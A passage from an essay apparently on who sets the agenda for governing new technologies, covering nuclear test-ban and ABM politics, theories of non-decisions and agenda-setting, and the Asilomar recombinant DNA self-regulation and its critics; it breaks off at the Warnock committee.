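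Most Americans did support a test ban that also applied to the Soviet Union. In 1955 and 1956, interviewers asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, and 15% said yes and 80% said no. They then asked those who said no about an agreement under which every country would stop, and 62% of them thought it was a good idea. These people were about 50% of the whole sample, so with the 15% who had said yes, roughly 65% could accept a joint ban. This majority existed before the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson took up the issue in 1956 and before President Eisenhower backed a treaty. Leaders seem to have found this support rather than created it, although few people considered the subject urgent.

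The scientists who publicised the dangers did increase public knowledge. The share of Americans who could say what fallout was rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest increase in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear issue. But people could know about fallout and still distrust the Soviet Union more. Even in 1961, a majority did not think there was enough radiation in the air to be an immediate danger.

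Graham's case against fallout as a cause has two weaknesses. His polls are American, but much of the pressure came from Japan, India and Britain. He also finds that officials usually mistake the views of politically active people for those of the public. If so, a small, noisy movement could have influenced a government despite the low poll figures.

The evidence for private expert channels is also mixed. In 1952, when the public was paying no attention, Vannevar Bush proposed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking a ban, but Truman went ahead with the test. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met officially in Geneva in 1958 and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting tests. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations to record underground explosions, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that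 December. But the stations were meant for a complete ban, and the two governments never agreed on how many inspections it would need. The treaty they signed didn't require the stations, because countries could detect tests above ground from a distance.

The terms of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty fit both explanations, public alarm over fallout and expert work on verification. A government worried about fallout would stop atmospheric tests first, and so would a government that insisted on being able to detect violations. Alarm over fallout probably did more to keep a test ban under discussion from 1954 on, while the experts did more to establish what each side could verify. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 explains the timing better than either, because it frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into looking for an agreement they could sign.

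### Adler and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the late 1950s, some American strategists and scientists gave up on abolishing nuclear weapons and began to ask how to make them less likely to be used. Many of them contributed to *Arms Control* (1960), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, calls them an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs about causes and a common policy aim. He sees it as several factions united mainly by their opposition to rival schools, including those that wanted full disarmament and those that wanted clear superiority.

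Their least intuitive idea was that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds a defence that can shoot down 100. The defence would be nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 missiles would get through. But if the side with the defence struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, it could shoot down the remaining 100. The rival would therefore see the defence as preparation for an attack and build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis. On this reasoning, both countries are safer if neither has missile defences.

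Adler argues that leaders had to rely on theories because no one had experienced a war between nuclear powers, and that this community supplied those theories. Its members took posts and advised officials under President Kennedy, and explained their ideas to Soviet counterparts at Pugwash and other meetings. In June 1967, when the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences, Kosygin was indignant that anyone would object to a country protecting its people. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted each side to two small defended sites. In Adler's view, Soviet leaders had adopted an understanding that American experts had developed.

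The rival explanation is that the Soviet leaders pursued the same interests in new circumstances. By about 1970 they had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and the US Senate had narrowly approved a defensive system that might outperform their own. A treaty would stop an expensive race that they could lose. They also kept the defences around Moscow and went on building missiles that could destroy American ones in their silos, which suggests that they had not fully accepted the theory.

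American politics also mattered. The experts had not stopped President Johnson from ordering a missile defence in 1967, but residents near Chicago, Seattle and other cities objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and in 1969 President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities. Interests and costs seem to explain why a deal became possible around 1970 better than Adler's account does. His account is better at explaining why the deal took the strange form of a promise to remain vulnerable, since a government that only wanted to save money could have proposed limiting almost any weapon. His case would be considerably stronger if Soviet records showed that Soviet leaders changed their minds about defence before the American programme threatened the Soviet Union.

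### Dahl's objection to guardianship

Neither electorate voted on whether to remain vulnerable. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that democracy did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) asked whether such policy should be decided democratically at all. He called the alternative guardianship, which Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival* summarises as the principle that only a small minority of people are qualified to govern.

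Nuclear weapons are among the strongest cases for guardianship. The subject is technical, much of the information is secret, and a mistake could be irreversible. In 1946, a third of Americans did not know the purpose of the body that might have controlled the bomb. Most people already defer to surgeons and pilots when far less is at stake.

Dahl replied that, besides technical knowledge, guardians would need to know what the public good is and have the virtue to pursue it when it conflicted with their own interests. Training in physics or strategy provides neither. Suppose experts agree that a new policy would halve the yearly chance of nuclear war from 2% to 1%, but would raise the deaths in such a war from 10 million to 30 million. Expected deaths would rise from 200,000 a year to 300,000. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths should reject the policy, while someone who wants above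 all to avoid nuclear war should accept it. The experts have no special authority to choose between these aims, and in reality they could not supply such exact figures.

In June 1945, Franck's committee and Oppenheimer's panel had access to much the same physics but gave opposite advice about using the bomb on Japan. Franck's group seems to have understood the limits of its expertise. It wrote in the preamble to *The Franck Report* that it did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, and then explained why it felt obliged to speak anyway.

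Dahl's argument shows that experts have no special right to decide, but it does not show that voters would decide well or settle which voters should count. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* points out that nuclear weapons could kill people far beyond the country that owns them, so even a perfectly democratic decision in that country would exclude most of the people at risk.

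## Theories of who controls the agenda, from 1960

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl reported that he had looked for a ruling elite in New Haven, Connecticut, and found none. He traced who got their way on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. Different people prevailed on each, and he concluded that almost any dissatisfied group could find a spokesman among the city's politicians. Steven Lukes objects in *Power*, first published in 1974, that Dahl studied only groups that had gotten a hearing, never those that had tried and failed. Someone who can keep a question from coming up doesn't need to win a vote on it. From about 1960, political scientists therefore began to study who decides which questions come up, as well as who prevails when they are decided.

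### Schattschneider and the scope of conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of *The Semisovereign People* (1960), that the outcome of politics depends on which of many possible conflicts becomes dominant. He drew the political world as a circle that different lines could cut in two. Each line divides people differently, so a politician who changes the subject can change the majority.

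Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators want to spend public money on a new technology, and 70 want its makers to pay for any harm it does. The makers have 60 supporters if the legislature debates funding but only 30 if it debates liability, even though no legislator has changed their mind. The makers would do better to keep the debate on funding than to spend their time persuading people about liability.

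Schattschneider also thought that the outcome of a dispute depends on the scope of conflict, meaning how many people become involved and who they are. The side losing a private dispute has a reason to bring in onlookers, while the winning side wants to keep them out. The atomic scientists appealed to the public in 1945, after losing the argument inside the Manhattan Project. Involving onlookers is risky because they bring their own concerns, such as many voters' wish to keep the secret of the bomb.

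If this account is right, the first public warnings about a new technology should come from insiders who have lost an argument, and the insiders who won should describe the matter as technical. Public alarm that began among people with no connection to the field would be evidence against the account.

### Non-decisions and dirty air in Indiana

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz noted that sociologists studying American towns regularly found that a few people held power, while political scientists regularly found that many did. They thought both groups had missed something. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described "nondecision-making", in which people manipulate a community's values, institutions and procedures to limit decisions to safe issues. In a nondecision, nobody proposes a ban in the first place, which is different from a council debating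 the ban and deciding against it.

Their example was a small town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. Its school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, so no one had to refuse them anything. The administrators knew that the town's leaders held rural values, were mostly not professionals and settled every issue by unanimous vote.

Critics asked how anyone could study something that had not happened. Nelson Polsby pointed out that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and that an outsider who picks the important ones is likely to pick those he would have liked to see happen. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible,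 but they thought a researcher could observe both the grievance and the customs and rules that hold it back.

Matthew Crenson made the best-known attempt to do so in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, and Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the city.

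US Steel rarely opposed pollution control openly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that dirty air was terrible "and pat you on the head", then do nothing. He wished there had been a fight. Crenson concluded that people in Gary had anticipated how the company might react, so its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject from coming up. When the subject did come up, largely because the state or federal government might act, the company influenced the law's contents without taking any action.

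The comparison is a good answer to Polsby, because East Chicago's residents had got a pollution law, so Crenson did not have to invent a wish for clean air on behalf of Gary's residents. It is a weaker answer to Wolfinger. People in Gary may have wanted clean air just as much but had more reason to fear for their jobs, since most of the city depended on one employer. Lukes assumes that pollution control would not have caused unemployment. If it would have, Gary's residents could have reluctantly kept quiet to protect their jobs.

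Comparing two cities that differ in both their industry and their parties also cannot show which difference mattered. Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally hindered the issue too, because clean air benefits everyone and gives a party few specific favours to hand out. But where industry was thought powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise, since the party could use it to bargain with industry. By this reasoning, Gary's party should have helped the campaigners, so US Steel's reputation becomes more important to the explanation. A weakness of the interviews is that leaders who had neglected pollution might have exaggerated industry's power to excuse themselves.

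Non-decisions about a new technology are harder to find than non-decisions about air pollution, which Crenson studied, because people who have never heard of a technology have no grievance for anyone to suppress. A fair test would compare places that get the same technology but depend on its makers to different degrees. Crenson's findings suggest that a government that relies on a single firm for jobs and taxes will consider the technology's harms later than one that hosts several rival firms, even if the single firm never lobbies.

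Bachrach and Baratz went further in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), arguing that in a reasonably stable political system, the people who shape the underlying norms, precedents and procedures have the most power, more than those who make decisions or set agendas. If they were right, a professional code that a few scientists write while a technology is new could matter more than a later vote in parliament.

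### News coverage and public concern

Lippmann had argued that people respond to a picture of the world that they get largely from the press. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested one part of this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They borrowed their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

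The researchers drew names at random from lists of registered voters in five precincts of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and kept only people who had not definitely decided how to vote. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers asked 100 of them which issues the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Meanwhile, the researchers sorted political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes into 15 categories and separated major items, such as lead stories, from minor ones.

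Voters' emphasis on issues correlated with the emphasis in major news items at 0.967 and in minor items at 0.979. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' concerns were closer to the coverage as a whole than to coverage of their own side, which suggests that they did not notice only news about their favoured candidate.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. They seem to rest on only five main issues, and two of these, foreign policy and law and order, took up so much of the coverage that agreement on them alone would produce a high correlation. The study also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it did not test whether the people who read most about crime were the ones who worried about it.

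Causation is a bigger problem. War and riots could have worried voters and editors independently, or editors could have printed what they knew readers cared about. McCombs and Shaw admitted that they had not proved influence, but argued that few voters see a campaign for themselves and that the nine outlets, all based outside Chapel Hill, were unlikely to be following its residents. But editors could have been following a national audience with the same worries, and a voter with a son in Vietnam did not need a newspaper to make him think about the war. In a later overview, McCombs reports that most comparisons of media and public agendas have found correlations of at least 0.5, but repeated correlations do not establish influence if the same events keep affecting both agendas.

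*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2018), a talk by the political scientist Gary King about his work with Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, explains why nobody had previously run a large experiment on the news media's influence. Journalists insist on total control over what they publish and when, and a scientist running an experiment needs the same control. The team negotiated with outlets for five years and persuaded 48 of them, mostly small, to take part.

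King, Schneer and White (*Science*, 2017) chose groups of these outlets to write articles on subjects the researchers had approved, and assigned the publication dates at random. Because the dates were random, an event such as a riot or a speech could not explain why the articles appeared in one week and not another. Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts over the week. These figures imply about 21,000 posts on a normal day and 147,000 in a normal week, so the articles added roughly 9% to a week's discussion, which is still a large effect for a few mostly small outlets.

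The experiment is much better evidence than the Chapel Hill study that news coverage causes public discussion, but it measured posts rather than voters' priorities. People can post about a subject without thinking it important or letting it affect their vote, and those who post about politics are not typical citizens. The experiment also doesn't show who persuades editors to cover a subject.

If McCombs and Shaw are right, concern about a new technology will rise and fall with the amount of coverage, whichever side the articles take. Their argument that voters have no other source of information is stronger for a technique still in the laboratory than for war or crime, but it gets weaker once people start using the technology themselves.

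### Kingdon's three streams

John Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up an idea after ignoring it for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. They considered the press less important than he had expected. Journalists mostly reported what the government was already doing, which suggests that the media can affect the public's agenda without much affecting the government's.

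Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, perhaps because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes before anyone has identified a problem the proposals could solve. The political stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait for a window and present their favoured proposal as the answer.

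One of his cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed sum that patients pay in advance. Such schemes had existed in America for decades. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted to slow the rise in medical costs, and Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, offered it the idea under a new name. In 1973 Congress passed a law to support these organisations.

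Kingdon also found that presidents, their senior appointees and members of Congress do most to decide which problems get attention, while academics, career officials and congressional staff do most to decide which solutions are available. Experts' power is therefore more limited than the phrase "elites lead" suggests, because they cannot create the chance to pass a policy, though they may have the only finished proposal when that chance comes.

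The main difficulty with Kingdon's account is that almost any law looks like a meeting of three streams after it has passed. To test the account on a new technology, a researcher should list the proposals that specialists have written before a crisis. Kingdon would expect politicians to choose from that list, even if the specialists wrote those proposals for a different problem. If governments regularly wrote new rules from scratch after an accident, or adopted ideas that came from voters, that would be evidence against his account.

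### How nuclear power lost its closed circle

Kingdon's windows explain how change begins better than they explain why some policies stay the same for decades and then collapse. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took up that question in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group can control a policy for a long time if the subject has a favourable public image and institutions keep outsiders out of decisions. They called this arrangement a policy monopoly.

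Civilian nuclear power was their leading example. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Utilities and reactor makers were the other participants in nuclear policy. Outsiders had little reason to interfere while most people associated reactors with progress and cheap electricity.

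Baumgartner and Jones tracked the public image of nuclear power by classifying the titles of magazine articles as favourable or unfavourable. Most were favourable in the 1950s, but by the early 1970s unfavourable titles outnumbered them. Some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists had begun to doubt its safety rules, which gave local opponents expert arguments to use at licensing hearings. Opponents also went to other venues, the institutions with authority to decide. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to take environmental effects seriously when licensing reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost its powers in 1977, after which several less friendly committees shared the work.

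Bad publicity about nuclear power gave judges and legislators a reason to get involved, and each new hearing produced more publicity. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

A rival explanation is economic. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, while the cost of building reactors rose steeply, so utilities might have stopped ordering them even under the friendliest regulator. New safety requirements caused some of the extra cost, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. The economic explanation probably accounts for the end of orders better than Baumgartner and Jones do, but they better explain why Congress dismantled the institutions that had protected the industry.

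The monopoly over nuclear power policy broke up when experts disagreed and a committed minority found sympathetic courts and committees. Most voters had not yet changed sides, so mass opinion does not explain the timing well. In mid-1970s polls, more Americans still favoured building reactors than opposed it, and opinion turned clearly against them only after the Three Mile Island accident.

A new technology usually arrives with enthusiasm, and Baumgartner and Jones would expect its supporters to use that period to create friendly agencies that last after the enthusiasm fades. The resulting rules should then be stable for years and change quickly once critics damage the technology's image and find another venue for the issue. Countries with strong courts, several levels of government and competing committees should have more of these reversals than countries where one ministry decides.

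### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business influence depends on how closely voters follow an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. French managers came to accept an open market in companies, while managers in the other three countries kept much of their protection. Culpepper argued that the outcomes depended more on what organised managers wanted than on which party was in power.

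Managers prevail in quiet politics without needing bribes or threats, because few voters care about the rules. A politician gains almost no votes by spending months mastering takeover law, so she relies on people who already understand it, most of whom work for the companies concerned. Governments often let expert groups with strong managerial representation draft the rules, or let an industry write its own code. Journalists also depend on managers to explain what is at stake.

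When an issue's salience rises, politicians have a reason to learn the subject and compete over it. Expertise and private access become less useful to business, which has to find allies and defend itself in public, as it did over executive pay. Culpepper claims that business then loses a special advantage, though it may still win.

Culpepper also distinguished formal rules, such as laws, from informal ones, such as an industry's own code. Where salience is low and the rules are informal, companies largely govern themselves. Most new technologies start this way, so he would expect their makers to prefer voluntary codes and to accept binding laws mainly when public attention makes doing nothing risky. If a government imposed costly rules on a united industry while voters paid no attention, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

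Gary fits Culpepper's theory poorly. Residents could see and smell the pollution every day, so the subject's obscurity does little to explain their silence. Culpepper assumes that voters do not care enough to follow an issue, while Crenson allows that they may care but see no point in raising it. A poll could help distinguish the two explanations. If people say a technology's harms matter greatly to them but politicians still do not mention it, Crenson's explanation fits better. If few people have a view, Culpepper's fits better, and publicity alone might weaken the industry's control.

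## Scientists' rules for recombinant DNA and embryo research, 1973–1990

In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote early norms for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Hardly anyone outside their field had heard of the technique. Bachrach and Baratz considered early norms of this kind very powerful. Unlike the atomic scientists before Hiroshima, the biologists could discuss their work openly, and the government agency that funded most of it was willing to enforce the rules they agreed on.

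### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial genes. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and one step of the plan would have put the hybrid into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) reports that Berg consulted colleagues and put off the *E. coli* step. Donald Fredrickson wrote as an insider. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in 1975 and had to turn the scientists' agreement into working rules.

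By June 1973, splicing DNA had become much easier. At a specialist meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had used an enzyme to join DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked to discuss the dangers, and on the last morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop work. The participants also agreed to publish the letter, which extended the conflict beyond those at the meeting.

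The Academy turned to Berg, who brought six colleagues together for a day in April 1974. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

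Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *DOOMSDAY* likened the pause to the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to keep atomic data from the Germans. The biologists had several advantages. Only a handful of laboratories could do the work, leading figures from some of them had signed the letter, an upcoming meeting might end the pause, and no government was racing to finish the same experiments for a war.

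### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg settled the invitation list himself. About 90 participants were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Nearly all were scientists, most of them in molecular biology or a related field. There were a few lawyers, some researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric, and 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

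Science for the People, an activist group with molecular biologists among its members, sent an open letter arguing that scientists could not wisely regulate the research alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. Conference participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

The scientists had trouble agreeing among themselves. The panel on animal viruses thought most work could resume under existing precautions for moderately risky cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report demanding specially weakened bacteria and viruses first, and a day later the panel moved partly towards his position. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions another panel had proposed. Specialists in each kind of organism also feared that people unfamiliar with their work would restrict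 it most.

On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen if someone fell ill. One suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought the scientists left that session more determined to reach their own agreement. The organisers spent the night drafting one. Just before lunch the next day, Berg called for a show of hands on the amended text while Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had worried that recommendations would become law. The following day, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the text as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

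### Matching containment to risk

The agreement's principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels. Minimal-risk work required only laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking. Low-risk work also required a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that might produce airborne droplets. At moderate risk, researchers would work under negative air pressure, which keeps air flowing into the laboratory. High-risk laboratories needed air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of all waste.

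A second kind of barrier was biological. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist based in Britain, championed using bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea helped make agreement possible because such organisms could reduce the need for expensive buildings.

Experiments joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could go ahead at the minimal containment level. Copying DNA from mammals or birds needed a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, because such DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Scientists were still expected to defer some experiments, such as those using toxin genes, DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or more than ten litres of a culture that could make a harmful product.

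The NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. They gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Even a few survivors could matter because bacteria multiply, and Brenner had warned before the meeting that accidents in this field are "self-replicating".

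The weak point of the rules was the estimate of risk, which Berg and colleagues conceded would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They also restricted some of the experiments that could have improved it. Collingridge described this dilemma five years later. Much as he would advise, they chose to start with strict rules and revise them as evidence came in. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation partly because the NIH could change them more easily.

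### What the organisers left out

The participants at Asilomar debated laboratory accidents, and the organisers kept most other subjects off the agenda. They treated biological weapons as a problem that a recent international convention had dealt with. At the closing session, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. But Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme that involved members of its delegation.

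The genetic modification of human beings was also missing. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical consequences of the research, including whether it might lead to engineering people (Inf'OGM, 2025).

The omission of commerce was more awkward. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in 1974, the same year both men signed the call for a pause. Berg was horrified to discover this a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb argues that if the public had known, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich. The patent later brought the universities more than $200 million. Participants setting rules for a technique should have known who stood to profit from it, although nothing suggests that the money decided anyone's vote,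 and Cohen voted against the agreement.

One of the few non-scientists at Asilomar reunited many of the meeting's leaders 25 years later. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the consensus at the reunion was that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers deliberately narrowed the questions. The people who controlled the agenda at Asilomar thus explained what they had done, whereas Crenson had to infer the reasons for Gary's silence.

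### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected and, after failing to stop it inside the university, took their case to the city. This fits Schattschneider's argument that the losing side in a dispute tries to draw in outsiders. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed confronting Harvard, held the first public hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. In July the city council called for a three-month moratorium on experiments at P3 and above, and later extended it.

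The city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a small group of residents, none of them molecular biologists. Its members included a structural engineer, a doctor, a nun who worked at a local hospital and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who later wrote a history of the controversy. A former mayor who ran a heating-oil business chaired it. The board questioned scientists on both sides for several months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards such as further tests of the organisms and monitoring of workers' health. In February the council made the rules binding on private companies as well as universities. It also created a permanent biohazards committee to inspect laboratories and review proposed experiments.

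The board's decision is good evidence for Dewey's view that citizens can judge expert findings if they have the time and the facts. It also suggests that the scientists' safety rules could survive scrutiny by people with no stake in the research. It is weaker evidence that the public accepted the scientists' choice of questions, because the city had asked the board only whether the work would endanger public health. A board with a wider brief might have disagreed with the scientists about patents or human genetics.

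National politicians were harder to satisfy. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The NIH could enforce its rules at a university by withholding grants, but it had no such power over companies. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, which would have temporarily overridden local rules such as those in Cambridge. Kennedy's 1977 bill would have given control to a new national commission.

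None of the bills passed. Some members of Congress wanted strict penalties, some trusted scientists, and others wanted to leave the matter to towns and states. Scientists lobbied hard, and the evidence increasingly supported them. In June 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. Under Culpepper's theory, the scientists should have lost ground once the subject became prominent. They did lose their privacy, but they kept control of most of the rules, probably because their opponents disagreed with one another and no one had fallen ill.

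The scientists did not feel they were winning. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to *Distillations* magazine. The revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for work with *E. coli* and made universities more responsible for enforcement. By then the government had also insisted on more lay members for the NIH's advisory committee. Fredrickson feared they would not understand the science, but later decided they had helped to calm the politics.

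### Whether Asilomar is a model

Admirers of Asilomar point out that the scientists postponed experiments they badly wanted to do, against their own career interests. They went from a first letter to working rules in less than two years, a speed few legislatures could match. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, credited the conference with starting an exceptional era in the public discussion of science policy. No one is known to have accidentally created an epidemic germ with recombinant DNA techniques in the decades that followed.

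The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the rules worked, because there would also have been none if the danger had never existed. The NIH relaxed its rules without ill effects, so the danger was probably small. Fredrickson reasonably thinks that nobody should judge the decisions of 1975 by facts that emerged later. A better argument for Asilomar than the absence of a disaster is that the participants did not know how dangerous the work was, chose to be careful, and left room to change their minds.

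Critics object less to the safety rules than to how the debate narrowed. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Krimsky traced how a debate about the power to redesign living things became one about laboratory hazards. Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that commercial and professional interests, as well as new evidence, drove the relaxation of controls. The specialists at Falmouth mainly asked whether a laboratory strain could start an epidemic. Scientists then cited the answer as general reassurance, although it was a separate question whether a modified microbe might harm the person working with it.

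Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made the most general version of the charge in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that when scientists define a problem as the risks they know best, everyone else has to defer to them, and anyone who raises a different concern appears not to understand the science. They blamed Asilomar's narrow agenda for part of the later conflict over genetically modified crops, because the scientists had not considered deliberate releases into the environment. Hurlbut added in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation may win acquiescence for a while but has ended up producing "reactive distrust".

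The critics are right that the scientists narrowed the question, since participants have said so themselves. Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to test, because most people have probably never heard of Asilomar and have many other reasons to distrust scientists. A broader meeting might not have agreed on anything. But the organisers could have kept their agenda narrow and asked someone else to take up the rest. They recommended annual workshops on hazards but proposed no forum to discuss weapons, human genetics or profits.

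The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, tried broader participation. About 300 people from six continents attended, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the meeting's organisation, described three rival memories of the 1975 meeting: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an "elitist, exclusionary and self-serving attempt to subvert regulation". The organisers did not ask participants to choose between them.

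This time the programme included weapons, ownership, the release of organisms into the environment and AI in biology. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, participants spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties" rather than a single statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of attendees. One condemned biological weapons. Two others only set out the arguments for and against using genetic engineering in conservation. Cobb noticed that nobody debated modifying human embryos.

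Despite the longer guest list, civil society groups issued an open statement during the meeting that challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything it might propose, as GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported. The two meetings suggest that a broad, representative conference will struggle to be quick and decisive. People who cite Asilomar as a precedent, as AI researchers did when they met there in 2017, usually want its speed, but following its example would probably repeat its omissions.

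### The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit

Britain moved more slowly on human embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Her 16-member committee included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, but only one specialist in embryo development, Anne McLaren. It mainly had to decide what, if anything, scientists may do to a human embryo, a moral question that laboratory containment could not resolve.

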